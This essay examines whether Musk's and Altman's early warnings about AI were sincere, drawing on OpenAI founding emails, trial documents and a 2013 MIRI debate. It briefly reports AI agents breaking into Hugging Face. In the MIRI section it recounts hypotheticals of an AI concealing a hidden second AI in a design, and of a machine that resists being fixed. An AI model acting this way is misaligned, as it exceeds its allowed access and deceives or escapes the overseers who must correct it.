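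This is an odd argument from a man who had compared AI developers to people summoning a demon. Somebody who feared extinction would not normally want AI to go faster, and a ban imposed after a disaster would be too late if the disaster had killed everyone. Musk was probably choosing an argument that would appeal to Hassabis. People who sincerely want a law often do this, so it doesn't show that he was lying, but it makes the reply poor evidence of what he feared. The reply is also poor evidence of a plot against DeepMind, because he would have reassured Hassabis in much the same words whether he hoped to protect the public or to hold back a competitor.

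Five days after contacting Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk accepted an invitation to take part and offered to host the meeting at SpaceX's headquarters. He says it became clear to him afterwards that the board was "a façade to try to slow down any regulation of AI".

The timing is suggestive, but Google had owed DeepMind this board for more than a year, and few companies could organise such a meeting from scratch in five days. Musk accuses the incumbent of using a show of safety to avoid regulation, the reverse of his critics' charge that the challengers used safety to obtain it. The only account of the exchange comes from Musk's side, in a document his lawyers wrote nine years later. Even so, the exchange shows that Google's AI chief took the letter seriously enough to ask about it, and that Musk knew by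 April whom the rules would affect first.

### A case of mistaken identity

Musk says in the same complaint that the letter came out on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including his own and those of Stephen Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He appears to have confused it with the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which matches all those details. It has 11,251 signatures and is dated 28 October 2015 on the institute's website.

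The institute's letter, which DeepMind's founders also signed, calls for research and does not mention regulation. It also appeared too early to be the letter to the government that Altman approached Musk about. Galef (2015) announced it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), published the same day, already listed Musk among more than 70 signatories. Altman approached Musk two months later.

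The *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which Musk and Shivon Zilis filed that November, still describes Musk drafting the letter with Altman but no longer claims that anybody published it, so Musk seems to have noticed the problem with that claim. The letter probably never came out. An appeal to the President with famous names on it would have been news, and Musk's lawyers, who had good reason to look for it, produced a different letter.

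### Why Altman wanted to wait

Altman explained his plan for the letter in an email to Musk on 24 June 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces from the court record. Four of the email's five points concern the new laboratory. In the fifth, Altman proposed to "wait for this to get going" and then release the letter himself, with a message saying that now that they were building AI, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

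The letter about regulation predated the first known proposal for a laboratory by at least two months, and in the email Altman was postponing it in favor of the newer project. The Verge reversed this order when the email became a trial exhibit in April 2026, taking it to mean that the laboratory was going to write the letter.

He may have done so because a call for rules is more persuasive coming from someone who will have to obey them. In March, Altman was an investor commenting on other people's research, but once he had his own laboratory, he could say that he was asking for limits on himself. The message he drafted fits this explanation well. But he may simply have cared more about the laboratory and thought that the rules could wait.

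If Altman postponed the letter to give it more weight, we would expect him to have released it soon after OpenAI's launch, which came 170 days after the email, and its rules to have applied to OpenAI. If he postponed it because he put the laboratory first, the letter could easily have been delayed month after month until everybody forgot it.

The letter apparently never appeared, which favours the explanation that the laboratory mattered more to Altman over the explanation that he was saving the letter for greater effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 30 per cent chance the letter would never appear if he was saving it, and an 80 per cent chance if the laboratory mattered more. Someone who began with even odds should then think it about 73 per cent likely that the laboratory mattered more.

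The offer to leave Musk off supports the same conclusion. Musk was by far the best-known person attached to the letter, so dropping him was unlikely to give it more weight. The email doesn't include a reason, but perhaps Musk had lost interest in signing, or Altman thought that Musk's talk of demons would put officials off. Altman's remark about people getting behind the letter later also suggests that few had agreed to sign so far, which would be a more ordinary reason to put it aside.

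A founder could put the laboratory first and still be sincere about the danger. Altman thought superhuman machines were probably decades away, in which case a six-month delay would hardly matter. He may have meant to return to the letter and then been too busy hiring. Musk had less excuse, because he had written the previous November that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, yet he agreed to the delay in three words. But his reply covered five points, so he may not have given the letter much thought.

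By October, Altman was proposing a different safeguard. The Verge describes an email in which he suggested that he and Musk be the first two members of a "Safety Board", which would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. The board might have been useful, but it would have had the founders supervising themselves, whereas about seven months earlier Altman had called for rules that bound every developer. He may still have supported public rules, but the known emails from that autumn don't show him working on them.

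OpenAI's leaders returned to the subject in May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Altman had held much the same view in 2015. But OpenAI was an incumbent by 2023, so the statement can't substitute for the letter he meant to send when his laboratory was new.

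The delay weakens the regulatory reading. If Altman had wanted to burden Google, June 2015 would have been an excellent time to publish, because Google was ahead and he had no laboratory for the rules to restrict. Each month he waited made it more likely that the rules would bind him too. The delay fits the regulatory reading only if he wanted a say over the rules, since officials are more likely to consult the head of a laboratory than a blogger.

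The postponement fits the recruitment reading somewhat better. Petitioning the President to regulate AI might have put off the researchers Altman hoped to hire away from Google. But he doesn't give this as a reason, and the letter he planned to release after the launch would have reached the same people.

### "Aggressively support all regulation"

Altman first suggested a laboratory to Musk in an email on 25 May, a month before he postponed the letter. The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, ends with a promise: "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation."

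Altman had said something similar in public less than three months earlier, when he had no laboratory and wasn't asking anybody for money, so he didn't invent his support for regulation to please Musk. But when he made the promise, he needed Musk's money and name, and Musk wanted regulation and was helping him write a letter demanding it. An opportunist would have written the same sentence, so the promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

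The word "all" makes Altman's statement to Musk look more like a sales pitch. In the essay, he had complained of over-regulation and wanted rules that produced "minimal drag on innovation". Someone with that view wouldn't support every regulation, and he presumably didn't expect Musk to take him literally. If he had meant it even loosely, the letter was the obvious place to start, but he postponed it thirty days later. Musk and Zilis also accuse OpenAI of helping to defeat SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but even if the accusation is true, conduct in 2024 is weak evidence of what Altman intended in 2015.

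The promise also gives little support to the regulatory reading. Somebody who planned to escape the rules he wanted for Google would have been foolish to promise his main backer that their own laboratory would obey all of them. He wrote "comply" in a private email, where he had no public to impress. He could have broken the promise later, but the email contains no hint of a rule that would spare them.

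### Musk's meeting with President Obama

In the state complaint, Musk says he also met with Barack Obama in 2015, explained the dangers of AI and argued for regulation. He felt that Obama understood, "but regulation never came".

He told the story somewhat differently under oath in 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* quotes him as saying, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI." Telecom Live's *Elon Musk’s testimony against Sam Altman in OpenAI trial* adds that the two men were alone and that Musk spent an hour on the subject. In this version, Obama thought AI wasn't yet good enough to seem frightening. The accounts don't contradict each other, since Obama could have understood the danger and still thought it remote. But he sounds more persuaded in the complaint, and the request for regulation described there is only a general warning in the testimony.

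OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. The question isn't evidence, and Savitt wanted the jury to doubt how Musk portrayed himself. But Musk's story is weak on this point because neither Obama nor an aide confirms in these accounts what the two men discussed. Musk also had other business with the federal government, which was one of SpaceX's main customers.

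The best support for Musk's account of the meeting comes indirectly from Hassabis. If Hassabis did hear in April 2015 that Musk was preparing a letter to the President on AI regulation, then Musk was trying to get Obama's attention on the subject that year. That makes Musk's account more believable, but it doesn't establish what he said in the room, and the report of Hassabis's message also comes from Musk's lawyers.

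If the story is true, it is good evidence that Musk was worried, because he ran a rocket company and a car company and could have used an hour alone with a president to ask for many other things. Musk also testified that he talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone" until his brother told him that it was a buzzkill. Someone who raised the subject only for personal advantage probably wouldn't have bothered his family with it. But this too is Musk's own recollection, and he gave it to a jury he wanted to convince that he was a defender of humanity.

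### Was Google the target?

Both men wanted to stop Google from winning, and they said so in private. Altman told Musk in May that somebody other than Google should build advanced AI first. Musk's state complaint quotes a description of dinners he hosted after Google bought DeepMind, where guests discussed "ways to counter Google and promote AI safety". Musk presents the two aims as belonging together, and in the complaint he combines fear of an unsafe machine with the worry that AGI would make it nearly impossible for anyone to compete with Google.

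But they discussed beating Google with a laboratory. Neither man is on record as proposing a rule because it would hurt Google, or as working out how much any rule would burden it. The rules in Altman's essay would probably have burdened Google first, because Google was ahead, but they would also have burdened his own laboratory once it caught up. The funding proposal and the rule for the first superhuman machine could have favoured a newcomer, but he pursued neither in the emails that followed.

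A later exchange among the trial documents is more openly hostile. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a message whose writer saw little chance of a good future unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head* identifies the writer as Zilis. Musk answered that he doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way" and suggested they talk by phone that evening. If he had thought of regulation as a weapon against DeepMind, he could have mentioned it here. The reported lines don't mention it, though he may have brought it up on the phone.

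The documents therefore show rules that might have slowed Google and a separate wish to beat it, but not that Altman or Musk designed the rules for that purpose. A draft of the missing letter that exempted nonprofits, or an email about setting the checkpoint just low enough to cover DeepMind, would be strong evidence of intent. A draft that placed the same limits on every laboratory, including the one Altman was about to start, would be nearly as strong evidence in his favour.

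## Founding OpenAI: the private plan and the public appeal

On 25 May 2015, three months after his first essay on the danger of AI, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that many of the best fifty or so researchers would join. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the staff would earn start-up-sized rewards if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

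Altman's case for building the thing he had warned about takes up three sentences, and it needs more premises than he wrote down:

1. Nobody can stop AI, or delay it for long enough to matter.
2. Without a new laboratory, Google will probably build it first.
3. The world would be in more danger if Google came first than if the new laboratory did.
4. The new laboratory has a reasonable chance of winning.
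5. Its entry does not make everybody hurry so much that the extra danger outweighs the benefit.

The last three can be combined. Let g be the chance of catastrophe if Google wins, n the chance if the new laboratory wins, w the new laboratory's chance of winning, and r the extra risk from a faster race. Starting the laboratory makes people safer only if

r < w × (g − n)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20 per cent if Google leads and 10 per cent if the newcomer leads, and that the newcomer has a one in four chance of taking the lead. The newcomer's entry then lowers the expected risk by 2.5 percentage points, before counting any risk added by the race. If the race adds three points, the founders have increased the overall risk, even though they are twice as careful as Google.

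The case fails if Google is no more dangerous than the newcomer, which was a real possibility in 2015 because DeepMind's founders had shown concern for safety. It also fails if nobody can control a superintelligent machine, because then it hardly matters who builds it. Altman's own February essay leaned toward the view that nobody could.

His first premise treats stopping AI as all or nothing. In March he had asked governments to slow down the "bad guys", so he evidently thought some delay was possible, and ten extra years might help safety researchers a great deal. Anyone can also apply the same reasoning to their rivals, and each laboratory that acts on it makes AI harder to stop. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary rules out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Yet Axios also reports that OpenAI paused part of its work after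 its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a single company can at least stop some of its work for a while.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is less reassuring than Altman may have intended. The project's physicists set out to build a bomb before Germany did, and most of them kept working after they learned that Germany was not close to having one.

The email is weak evidence of what Altman believed. Asking whether anyone could stop AI suggests that he would have liked somebody to, but he was writing to a rich man who already felt that way. The argument would have been just as useful to an ambitious person with no fear of AI. One might expect a worried person to test its weakest premise, but in the known emails from that summer, nobody discusses whether a second laboratory would speed up the race.

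Musk at least saw that OpenAI could do harm despite its good intentions. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, quotes an April 2016 email in which Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for an early supercomputer and told him that OpenAI's goal was safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

### "Shut the company down"

The economist Dean Baker thinks this reasoning is a dodge. In September 2026 he compared the heads of the AI companies to a fertilizer maker that discovers its product causes cancer. Such a company should warn its customers, but it should also stop making the product. If it keeps shipping truckloads after the warning, he writes, something "doesn't add up". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the same objection in its title.

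When the fertilizer company closes, its customers stop breathing in its poison, but if OpenAI had closed, or never opened, people would still have faced whatever danger came from Google. A closer comparison would be a company that believes every fertilizer contains the poison and that it can make one with less. It would have a reason to stay in business, provided that farmers switched to its product instead of buying more fertilizer overall. Baker could fairly answer that a dishonest company would make the same claim.

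His objection was about 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026). People often fail to give up a fortune even when they think they should, so a founder who keeps such a company open may still be frightened. But Musk and Altman had no AI company to give up in 2015. They would have lost almost nothing by doing nothing, and they chose to build one. Either they accepted something like Altman's argument or they weren't very afraid.

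Musk had a stronger claim than Altman to have tried other approaches before founding OpenAI. He had invested in DeepMind to keep watch on it, tried to stop Google from buying it, paid for outside safety research and joined DeepMind's ethics board. Altman had written two essays and begun a letter to the government, which he put off in favour of the laboratory. Nobody had yet seriously tried to stop AI when he decided that it couldn't be done.

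Baker also suspects that the companies' real worry is smaller disasters, such as an AI destroying a bank's records or taking over a city's traffic lights, and the lawsuits that would follow. He thinks they want the government to protect them from liability. Even if this is true in 2026, it can't explain the founding of OpenAI, which had no product at the time that anyone could sue over.

### From "the first general AI" to "a leading research institution"

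By 24 June Altman had a plan to start the laboratory with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. He proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz govern the laboratory. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. The researchers would get Y Combinator shares, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest.

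This was a plan for a handful of people to build the most powerful technology in history and choose what to do with it. The public version, six months later, was much more modest:

| Text | Aim | Danger or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Altman to Musk, 24 June | To "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals | Safety as "a first-class requirement" |
| Musk to Altman, November | The "positive advent of strong AI", spread widely | Perhaps the biggest near-term existential threat |
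| Musk's draft opening, 8 December | To advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, without concentrating its power too much | Nothing about accidents or extinction |
| Altman's redraft, an hour later | The same, with AI not "in the hands of the few" | Nothing about accidents or extinction |
| Announcement, 11 December | The same, and to become a "leading research institution" | One sentence on possible damage to society |

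In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) predicted that AI would eventually match people at nearly every intellectual task. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed it, wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They presented human-level AI as something that might come within reach one day, not as their first goal, and they didn't mention extinction.

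*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied OpenAI's announcement on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible", without "safely". Scott Alexander quoted the shorter version on 17 December, so unless he misquoted it, the word was removed within a week. Neither Musk's draft nor Altman's had included it, so somebody chose to add it in the last three days before the announcement. Its removal may have been only a matter of style.

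Musk's November email is the most useful document in the series. Field recounts that Musk told Altman he would give the laboratory whatever time was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". He also decided to admit his involvement publicly, which he expected to shock many people.

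Altman was the one asking for money, so Musk had little need to impress him. Musk's later email about DeepMind leaves it unclear whether he feared extinction or a rival's victory. Here, in private, he gave existential danger as his reason for acting. But he also suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", so both fears were present.

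The founders therefore sounded more alarmed in private than in the announcement. If they had been using fear of extinction to attract people, they would probably have done the reverse. When Altman suggested naming the laboratory after Alan Turing, Musk liked the idea as long as the name didn't "sound too ominous". He wanted to avoid any echo of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it sounded too much like replacing humans.

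Musk, who did not need to be won over, wrote the first draft that left out extinction. This counts against a less flattering explanation, that Altman raised the subject to help win Musk over and dropped it when the audience changed. Many AI researchers found talk of extinction embarrassing, which would have given him a reason to drop it.

### Writing for recruits

The emails about the launch are the best evidence for the view that the warnings were a way to recruit researchers. On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and wrote that the main thing was that "our messaging appeals to the research community", or at least to the part of it they wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI could enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company, which he thought was the best way to become a leading institution.

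Musk wanted to aim the release a little more at the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He suggested ending it with a link to a longer, more technical version for recruits. By 8 December his emphasis had changed. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman, and he doubted that Brockman understood this, although Brockman had made much the same point to him sixteen days earlier.

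The timing also suited recruitment. MIT Technology Review pointed out that the announcement coincided with the biggest technical conference on AI, where most of the people OpenAI might want to hire had gathered. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was "literally cornering people" at the conference to keep them from joining.

Musk's name was part of the appeal from the start. In June Altman had told him that even if he had no time for the laboratory, his public support would "probably be really helpful for recruiting". Musk was by then the most famous person warning about AI, so recruits could associate his name with the warning even if the announcement left it out. He was also famous for rockets and electric cars, which appeal to engineers for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Sutskever later summed up the pitch to employees as "You're going to save the world." That pitch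 implied a danger, although a recruit could have thought first of Google's power rather than extinction.

Even so, the founders were discussing how to present a laboratory they had to staff, and a sincere founder would also want the press release to attract good people. Musk's remark about top talent is consistent with what he told the new staff on the day of the launch, that hiring the best people was their most important consideration. It is hard to see how he could have hoped to beat Google without them.

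### The argument about openness

Six days after the launch, Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, attacked OpenAI's promise to share its work. He imagined a group of rich and clever people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and send instructions to every household in the world. If a builder makes a mistake, the bomb destroys half the planet, and within a week the whole planet is gone.

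He then described AI as a race between two scientists. Dr. Good tests her machine until she is confident it's safe. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join her. But if she publishes her results as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast everybody moves.

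Alexander conceded that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Many people would then have AIs of similar strength, and nobody could use one to dominate the rest. He doubted both conditions. Following Bostrom, he thought there might be a "hard takeoff", in which a machine as clever as a cow in January is far beyond any human by February. He argued that evolution took millions of years to get from cows to early humans, but early humans took a tiny fraction of that time to develop nuclear weapons.

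He also thought that OpenAI had skipped the problem of control. Even after years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally directed people to drive off a cliff. Google could fix such errors, but a machine cleverer than its makers might not let them fix it.

In an interview with Altman and Musk, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether they would be handing their technology to a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs could restrain a few bad actors. He said he worried more about a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. He had taken the same position privately in June, when he wrote in a plan he sent Musk that the "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest.

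Alexander objected that the answer assumed somebody could use such a machine at all. He said he would "cry tears of joy" if anyone, even a Dr. Evil, had usable control over the first superintelligence. On this point, Altman's laboratory differed from his essay. In February he had feared a machine that kills people while pursuing some other goal. In December he and Musk talked mainly about who would own such a machine, and the announcement described no research on keeping it under control. Altman reportedly told Dario Amodei, whom he was trying to recruit, that the laboratory would concentrate on safety, though maybe not right away.

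Alexander had a low opinion of the founders' plan but believed they were sincere. He counted Musk and Altman among people "deeply concerned about AI risk" and was baffled by what they had done. His best guess was that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" because careless teams were moving so fast. He still defended the founders' sincerity in 2026.

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, warned that openness might increase the danger, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever summarised Alexander's worry accurately and conceded the main point. He wrote that OpenAI should "start being less open" as AI came closer. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered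 sharing everything the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

When Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning openness, the company published this exchange to show that he had agreed. In the main text of its reply, OpenAI (2024) ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

Sutskever's answer deals with only part of the criticism. If a hard takeoff is possible, the laboratory may not know how close it is to one until it's too late, and it can't take back what it has already published. He also didn't say how OpenAI would control the machine, or whether OpenAI's existence would make Google hurry.

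Sutskever's email shows a gap between what the founders told the public and what they planned. Altman had told Levy that "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," but in June he had told Musk that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. His public promise was broader than his private intention, so on openness he fails the test of telling different audiences the same thing. The email also provides a motive for making the promise broad.

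The gap between the private plan and the public appeal was narrower in writing, and it didn't last long. OpenAI's announcement said only that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish. In March 2016 Brockman prepared a statement for a Wired fact-checker admitting that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved it. People determined to keep up a false impression would not have volunteered that to a magazine.

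These emails are weaker evidence about the warnings of 2014 and early 2015. Brockman and Sutskever had played no part in those warnings, and nobody in the exchange discusses why Musk or Altman gave them. The emails are still a reason to be cautious about Altman's public statements. If he could describe OpenAI's openness in the most attractive terms in December, he could have done something similar with the danger in February. Musk agreed to a recruiting policy that he didn't expect to last, which is a milder fault, though it became awkward for him when he later sued.

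But the openness email also contains evidence that the founders were sincere. Sutskever was writing to three partners, with no recruit or journalist to impress, and he treated a runaway AI as something OpenAI had to plan for. If the founders had privately considered the danger a story for outsiders, they could easily have said so here. Instead, Musk took the criticism seriously enough to forward it, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

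### What the recruits gave up

OpenAI first offered its researchers $175,000 a year. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". He asked Musk whether he could raise everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. He thought the researchers were "all motivated by the mission" but that a rise would be a good signal. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary and asked the staff to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

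In an email to Musk in February 2016, Brockman listed what some researchers could earn elsewhere. The figure for Sutskever comes from later reporting:

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million a year from Google | A special arrangement |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year from Facebook, offered verbally | $275,000 and Y Combinator stock |
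| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 a year at Google, of which $600,000 was stock | The same as Zaremba, if he joined |
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year from DeepMind, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 | The same as Zaremba |

The founding team's stock was 0.25 per cent of Y Combinator. At the conversion rate in Brockman's email, it was worth about $260,000 then, and could be worth several times more if the shares did well over eight years. Schulman therefore gave up little or no money by choosing OpenAI over DeepMind. Zaremba gave up a great deal, at least if Facebook would have put its offer in writing. Goodfellow told OpenAI that money wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco Bay Area.

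Zaremba's willingness to give up several hundred thousand dollars in pay was a costly signal that he valued something at OpenAI very highly. It might have been the mission, the freedom to publish, the colleagues, or the chance to be early at something big. His decision doesn't show what Musk or Altman believed. Whether or not the founders intended this, the mission saved them money, because each recruit who accepted less pay for it left more for the next one.

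Low pay also helps a laboratory choose its staff. People who only want money will go to Google, so those who accept are more likely to care about the work. In his draft of the announcement, Musk admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the goal would matter more to the best people. The published version left out the pay and said instead that "the work is difficult". This change was probably wise, because Altman was arranging a pay rise that same day.

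The recruits' decisions are indirect evidence about the founders' sincerity. They had talked to Altman, Brockman and sometimes Musk, and had a lot of money at stake in whether those men meant what they said. If Altman had seemed bored by the danger in private, some of them would probably have noticed. But an insincere founder could also have persuaded them, and most of them may not have cared much about extinction.

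Altman bore some of the cost himself if the Y Combinator stock came from his own holdings, as he has since said. Musk offered SpaceX shares as an alternative. Both offers strengthened the laboratory, so they are evidence of how much the two men wanted OpenAI to succeed, but only indirectly of why they wanted it to.

### A billion dollars

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number" to "avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and proposed announcing $1 billion. He added, "This is real," and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

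He was choosing the figure for its effect. A billion dollars would have paid the nine founding staff listed in the announcement $275,000 each for 400 years. Computing power would eventually cost more than salaries, but the founders did not yet know how much they would need. They did say in the announcement that OpenAI expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

The donors gave far less than the amount pledged. PBS puts Musk's contribution at about $38 million. OpenAI counted less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Altman testified that Musk had supplied 28 per cent of the nonprofit's funding between 2015 and 2020, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. These figures are consistent and imply a total of about $136 million, less than a seventh of the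 pledge.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer made Musk explain the difference. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* adds that Musk publicly claimed in 2023 to have given $100 million. The article is a little unfair to him in attributing the whole $1 billion at launch to him, since the announcement attributed it to a group that included Altman, Brockman, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. But Musk had privately promised to make up any shortfall, so he was responsible for most of it in the end. In The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*, he describes his $38 million as "essentially free" funding for the others.

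The shortfall doesn't prove that the pledge was a bluff. Musk stopped his quarterly donations in 2017, during a fight over who would control OpenAI, and a donor may reasonably stop giving to an organisation he no longer trusts. He had warned Altman in October 2015 that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Field reports that Altman asked him for $30 million over five years in the same exchange. Field says this was on top of a $100 million commitment from Musk, but OpenAI's account suggests that the $100 million was the target for all donors together. If so, Musk gave more than Altman had first asked for, though less than he himself had promised.

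The pledge is weak evidence of Musk's sincerity, because breaking it led to little more than some embarrassing questions a decade later. The $38 million he actually spent is better evidence. It was nearly four times his gift to outside safety researchers, though still only about a third of one per cent of his fortune in early 2015. But it also gave him a place at the head of a laboratory that might build AGI, which the earlier gift had not.

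Musk's departure left OpenAI short of money. Altman testified that it was running "on a shoestring" and that in 2018 it raised just under $50 million of the $100 million it wanted, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The major donors listed there include the video-game executive Gabe Newell, foundations belonging to Hoffman and Moskovitz, and Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud.

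Concern about AI risk did bring OpenAI one very large donation. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, almost four-fifths of what Musk gave in all. OpenAI had approached it about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support for the laboratory in return for a board seat for its director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other member. It expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money. One of its reasons was that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, including its "concern about potential risks from advanced AI".

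This grant is the clearest case of the founders' reputation for worrying about AI helping them raise money, although it came two years after the warnings. Karnofsky would have been hard to fool with slogans, since he had read Altman's essays in draft and planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. A founder who cared only about the money might also have resisted giving him a say over safety, though young organisations often give large backers a board seat. But Karnofsky was not a detached judge. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

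Open Philanthropy's reasoning resembles Altman's email of May 2015. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore preferred a seat inside a leading laboratory to supporting only risk reduction from outside. It did so even though it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on spreading AI widely and knew that most of the laboratory's work went into making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy had no AI product to advertise and no researchers to lure away from Google. If its staff could fear AI and still fund its development, Musk and Altman could have done so too.

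## Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever as comparisons

Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever also came to fear advanced AI, and both later founded laboratories, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. But neither gave a famous warning in 2014 or 2015, so their records show how people in the same small circle dealt with the danger when they weren't campaigning about it.

### What Amodei argued in 2013

On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, spent several hours arguing with MIRI about its strategy. Holden Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, kept telling each other that the strategy was bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser defended it. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is 62 pages long.

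Scott Alexander cites the conversation as proof that Amodei was discussing the danger of AI long before he had a company. Amodei was discussing it, but he spent most of the conversation disputing MIRI's version of the danger.

MIRI thought developers would have to design an AI for safety from the ground up. Amodei pointed out that image-recognition programs already worked without anyone understanding how. He doubted that an AI containing such a program would necessarily be dangerous.

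Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy, at first by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything with smiley faces instead. Amodei called this a "very strangely written AI", because a machine that could make people smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference, but its programmers would have watched it produce happiness ten thousand times and wrongly assumed that happiness was its goal.

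Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make crippling mistakes about how the world works, so competence and safety would partly go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but said it could work without being safe.

Amodei and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about transparency, meaning how well people can read what an AI is planning. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a way to cure malaria and getting a design with a second AI hidden inside it under a harmless label. Amodei thought good tools for printing the machine's plans and predictions would catch this. Yudkowsky conceded that if the problem turned out easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier, and Amodei called that the "linchpin" of their disagreement.

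Amodei accepted that a superintelligence could in principle care only about making paperclips. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about officials, and noted that NASA took the risk from asteroids seriously.

The transcript is better evidence that Amodei was sincere than that he was alarmed. He had not yet founded a company, and he was telling people who feared AI where he thought they had gone wrong, which he would not have done if he were trying to flatter them. Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy later took him on as an adviser, but Amodei risked little with Karnofsky by voicing his doubts about MIRI, because Karnofsky shared many of them.

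### The recruit who said no

Amodei joined Baidu in November 2014, and a few months later Altman singled him out among the readers he thanked in his essays on machine intelligence. Altman's view in those essays that a good outcome was not the default is closer to MIRI's position than to the one Amodei had taken in 2013, so Altman didn't simply adopt Amodei's opinions.

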